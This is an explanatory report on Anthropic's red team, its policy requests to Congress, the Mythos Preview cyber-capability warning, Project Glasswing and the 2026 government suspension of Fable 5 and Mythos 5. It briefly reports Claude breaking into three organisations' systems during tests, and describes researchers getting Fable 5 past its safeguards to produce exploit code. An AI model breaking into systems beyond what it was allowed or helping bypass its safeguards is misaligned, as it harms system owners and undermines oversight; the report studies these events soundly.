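Graham told the hearing that three things should happen immediately. Congress should put CAISI's testing into law and expand it, AI developers and the government should have better ways to share information about threats, and companies should give defenders access to useful models. The written testimony also recommended rules on transparency and limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

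The case for permanent government testing came most directly from the red team's work. Graham testified that models could not complete most basic hacking tasks in 2023, began to do so reliably in 2024, and were beating people in some competitions in 2025. When abilities change this fast, a single assessment is soon out of date, so the government needs people who test continuously. The same results support giving models to defenders, since hacking skills can be used for both attack and defense. The request for threat-sharing channels came from the Threat Intelligence team's work on the espionage case.

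Anthropic had already proposed transparency rules in July 2025, before it discovered the espionage campaign. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* called for requiring developers to publish information about their safety practices and making it illegal to lie about compliance. The hearing gave Anthropic an occasion to repeat the proposal.

Chip controls were also existing policy, although the red team had contributed some evidence. The team had tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and judged that it had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. A later version refused only 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. Clark acknowledged that DeepSeek's models posed no materially new national-security risk. He argued that a shortage of chips was holding the company back, but he based this on press reports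 and the founder's statements rather than the team's tests.

Graham also argued that Anthropic could see and stop the Chinese hackers because they had to use an American model. If they had an equally good Chinese model, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." This is plausible, but it depends on what Chinese companies would build with more chips, which neither the investigation nor the red team's tests could show. Even so, in written answers after the hearing, Graham called chip controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have", the strongest language Anthropic used for any of its requests, although this one drew least on the team's own findings.

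### What became of the requests

President Trump had already weakened chip controls shortly before Graham spoke by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Two Democrats, Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, spent much of their time attacking that decision. Anthropic's position had some sympathy in both parties. CyberScoop reports that Republicans and Democrats at a closed briefing Graham led in May 2026 were concerned with keeping the American advantage in computing power.

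Government testing grew in importance but remained voluntary. A 2026 executive order told agencies to create a framework for early access to powerful models, but developers could choose whether to take part, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. In June, Anthropic was still asking Congress to make independent safety tests compulsory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques one proposal for mandatory CAISI testing, under which CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model.

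States moved first on transparency, while a federal framework remained a goal. California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, with Anthropic's support, and Anthropic published a framework for complying with it and called for a federal equivalent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of the laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that passed resemble what companies already do.

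There was little sign of the threat-sharing channels. In June 2026 Anthropic again asked for legal protection for companies that share information and for a dedicated government unit to combine their reports, which suggests the channels did not yet exist. Tools for defenders made the most progress, because Anthropic could provide them without waiting for Congress. It was already supplying models to security companies when Graham testified, and Project Glasswing followed in 2026.

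In December 2025 Graham wrote of "light-touch guardrails". Anthropic's next set of proposals, published six months later in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), went further. The company wanted large developers to submit to independent evaluation and favoured some legal way to block or deter dangerous releases. It offered several designs, including one in which an agency would have to go to court first. It also asked for enough funding to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as the current system, with fixes arranged in under a week. The proposals deal with developers' duties and society's defences, so leaving out chip exports doesn't mean that Anthropic had given up on export controls.

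The framework draws on the red team's findings only indirectly, as a reason to act, and the details of its proposals came largely from elsewhere. It never names the team or cites a particular test, though its main risks (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research) cover much of what the team studies. Anthropic made the connection on the public launch page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which pointed to the thousands of serious software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* singled this out as the company's evidence that the risks were real.

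### Whether officials can trust the messenger

Critics think Anthropic issues its warnings to promote its policy proposals. Jensen Huang has accused Amodei of regulatory capture, an attempt to get rules written in Anthropic's favour. Amodei rejects the charge. Huang's company would lose Chinese sales under the chip controls that Anthropic wants, but David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, made the same accusation. Clark has responded to suspicions about the team by saying that it exists to give everyone better information about powerful AI, and that Anthropic hopes publishing the team's work will lead other people to study the risks.

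Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. These thresholds cover Anthropic and exempt almost every start-up, which does not fit well with a plan to drive out small competitors. But Anthropic already publishes most of the documents it wants to make compulsory, so the rules would burden it less than a large rival that does not publish them.

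The warnings also help Anthropic win business in Washington. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that companies known for safety and transparency "help shape the rules" and get access to the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, thought having the team in the policy department probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and that it showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Troy's mention of a defence award during a cyberattack demonstration fits this description, as do Clark's written answers, which move from the dangers of DeepSeek to the case for giving every federal employee an AI assistant. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed that the advantage had limits.

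Anton Leicht's essay *Anthropic Against Itself*, written soon after the espionage report, doesn't accuse the company of bad faith. Leicht notes that Clark had openly described a strategy of making AI systems more transparent and then using the findings to argue for further policies. Critics took this as an admission. Leicht replies that there is "no fearmongering required", since anyone who sincerely believed in a danger would expect more information to strengthen the case for rules.

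Leicht is concerned about what listeners will do with the information. Anthropic wants to be a neutral authority on AI's effects, an advocate for particular laws, and a company that keeps its distance from the Trump administration. Leicht thinks it can't be all three. People who oppose its policies know that it gains from publishing its most alarming findings, so they give those findings less weight. Anthropic then has a reason to publish even more alarming findings. This could happen even if every finding were accurate, and it would do the most harm when Anthropic had an urgent warning to give. Leicht thinks the company should cut back its political activity to protect its credibility, though he admits that this would bring little benefit for several years.

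The December hearing doesn't support the most pessimistic version of this argument. Republicans and Democrats accepted Anthropic's account, and Ogles thanked the company for publishing it. But a story about Chinese hackers was politically useful to almost everyone there. Democrats could use it to argue against the chip sales, and Republicans to argue for staying ahead of China. A finding that supported rules the listeners didn't want would be a stronger test of Leicht's prediction.

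Clark offered Congress a way around the problem of motive. He wrote that Anthropic's expertise in national security was "limited relative to the federal government" and that the government should develop tests people would accept as legitimate. CAISI and the NNSA have shown that officials can do this work. But the public case for China's involvement in the espionage campaign, and for the 80 to 90 percent figure, rested on Anthropic's own investigation.

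Anthropic has also been less forthcoming about a failure of its own. After it disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, a group of House members asked for more information. In a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, they called the company's unwillingness to provide that information "deeply concerning". The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

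## The Mythos warning of 2026 and how governments responded

In early 2024, Claude could solve about 5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. A year later it solved about a third, and by late 2025 AI models were beating people in some hacking contests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, solved every Cybench task on the first attempt. The usual tests could no longer measure how capable the model was, so the Frontier Red Team had it look for new flaws in real software.

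*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities over several weeks. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws unknown to the software's developers. The model found them in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security.

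Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The team had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

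This jump came only a month after the team had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack, and attributed the new skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The warning therefore described what an unreleased model could already do.

Outsiders could check little of it at first, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and the team kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that anyone could later confirm it had them in April. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. The estimate of thousands of severe flaws is extrapolated from that sample. The announcement was a little more dramatic than the technical post. One of the announcement's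 three main examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that this flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to exploit.

### Briefings and Project Glasswing

Anthropic also briefed US officials privately, including staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. "The government has to know about this stuff," Clark said.

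Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The White House was nevertheless negotiating to use Mythos Preview inside the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help or harm national security. Their concession is good evidence that the warning got through, because they had no wish to flatter Anthropic. The dispute continued, and The Next Web reported in October that an appeals court had upheld the designation.

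Anthropic gave the model to defenders first instead of making it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

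By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October it made Glasswing part of a broader programme with three levels of access, for which any qualifying security team can apply.

This is the easiest outcome to attribute to the warning, because Anthropic acted without waiting for permission. But the 10,000 figure counts flaws that partners found, and a known flaw remains dangerous until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. It was talking to other organisations about how to do much more of this for open-source software.

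### Who got access first

Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still couldn't use Mythos Preview, although some other government agencies could, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA had been briefed on the danger but gained access only in June. Federal technology leaders complained privately that the White House cyber office hadn't properly explained how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026), so the government itself caused some of the delay in using it. The European Union also lacked early access, whereas UK AISI had tested the model and published its results by the end of April.

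Anthropic, a private company, had in effect decided whose software would be made safer first. It admitted in June that its first group had too few organisations from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, and Anthropic said it had worked with the government on the expansion, but it made the estimates itself.

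At least one of Anthropic's choices alarmed the White House. Officials said that the company had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and they threatened export controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing a threat.

The alternatives had problems too. A general release would have given the model to attackers as well as defenders, and waiting for governments to draw up a list would have taken time that defenders needed. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be better placed to run such projects.

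### The executive order

The White House planned to sign an executive order on powerful AI models on May 21 and invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted that period to be 14 days.

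President Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that the order cut the limit to 30 days and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations. Developers can choose whether to take part. A compulsory scheme was never likely, since the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

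According to AGORA's machine-written summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and called for classified benchmarks to measure what models can do. It is unclear whether the government has built the benchmarks. Anthropic's detailed late-June account of its work with officials doesn't mention them and treats a common evaluation standard as not yet agreed.

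The warning probably influenced this order more than it influenced any other government action. Anthropic said it had worked with officials on the order's approach for ten weeks, which would mean the work began about two weeks after the announcement. Early access, trusted partners and a clearinghouse all address problems that Mythos Preview had raised. But officials would soon have faced the same problems without Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small group of companies. The order's 30-day limit looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes.

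### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It made Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, available to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 2, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release of a model at this level. It had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, but officials could reasonably have wondered what had changed in the week since its June 2 statement.

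Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary on June 11 to say that users might be able to bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The next day the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

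In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic accepted that the order was legally binding but disputed the reasons for it. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, UK AISI and others. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like this, nearly all new releases would stop. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

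Officials gave a different account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). They said Anthropic had released the model knowing that users might get past the safeguards, and that it had failed to "honor" the new executive order. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix the problem. Sources on each side had reasons to blame the other, and because the order was voluntary, it is hard to establish what Anthropic had failed to honour.

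Graham, Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the April write-up, and their colleague Dave Orr were due to meet the Commerce Department on June 15. JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington* points out that Carlini had spent the spring warning that the technology had become a dangerous hacking tool, and was now helping to persuade Washington that it could safely return. These positions are compatible because a model can be dangerous without its safeguards and acceptable with them, but the distinction is awkward to explain to officials who have just learned that the safeguards are imperfect.

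The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

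Amazon's report prompted the directive, and the red team's findings were at most part of the background. Still, officials had spent two months hearing how dangerous a model of this kind could be, and they had no agreed way to judge whether a particular bypass exposed its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic began drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the shutdown. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Having such a scale in April might have prevented much of the confusion in June.

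*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. These promises are closer to what Graham had asked Congress for in December, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic made them after the government had shut down its best products.

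### Whether the warning was accurate

The April announcement may have been partly marketing. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and describing a model as too dangerous to release is good publicity for the models a company does sell. Independent tests are the best way to find out whether Anthropic exaggerated.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, and the model completed 73 percent of them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

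These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, though they are less alarming than the announcement. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, which a newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

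Academic researchers tested the skill that had worried the red team most. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, while no other model did so in any case under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. Lee and another specialist had privately discussed one of the model's approaches and dismissed it as too complex. Lee wrote that Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly".

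The team was right about the ability, but its estimate of how long others would take to catch up is harder to assess. In May and June Anthropic expected models of this class to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. It had done so by mid-May, about five weeks after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 was still well behind Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, but anyone who planned around a 6-month head start would have had far less time than they expected.

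UK AISI also underestimated how fast AI hacking ability was growing. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it was doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend. How long defenders have to prepare depends mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. They trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's 2025 tests and by less in later ones, but the institute cautioned that these gaps didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

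After April, UK AISI spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger defences than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had broken through in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time.

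Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The test still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would find it harder to get the same help. The institute hasn't yet reported results for Anthropic's newer models on this network, so the test doesn't show which company is ahead.

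Within eight months of the April announcement, another developer had models that could break into a much better protected network than the one Mythos Preview had compromised. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the results came out, after rating its hacking ability "Critical". In April, UK AISI had advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who can access their systems and keep good logs. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their resilience immediately.
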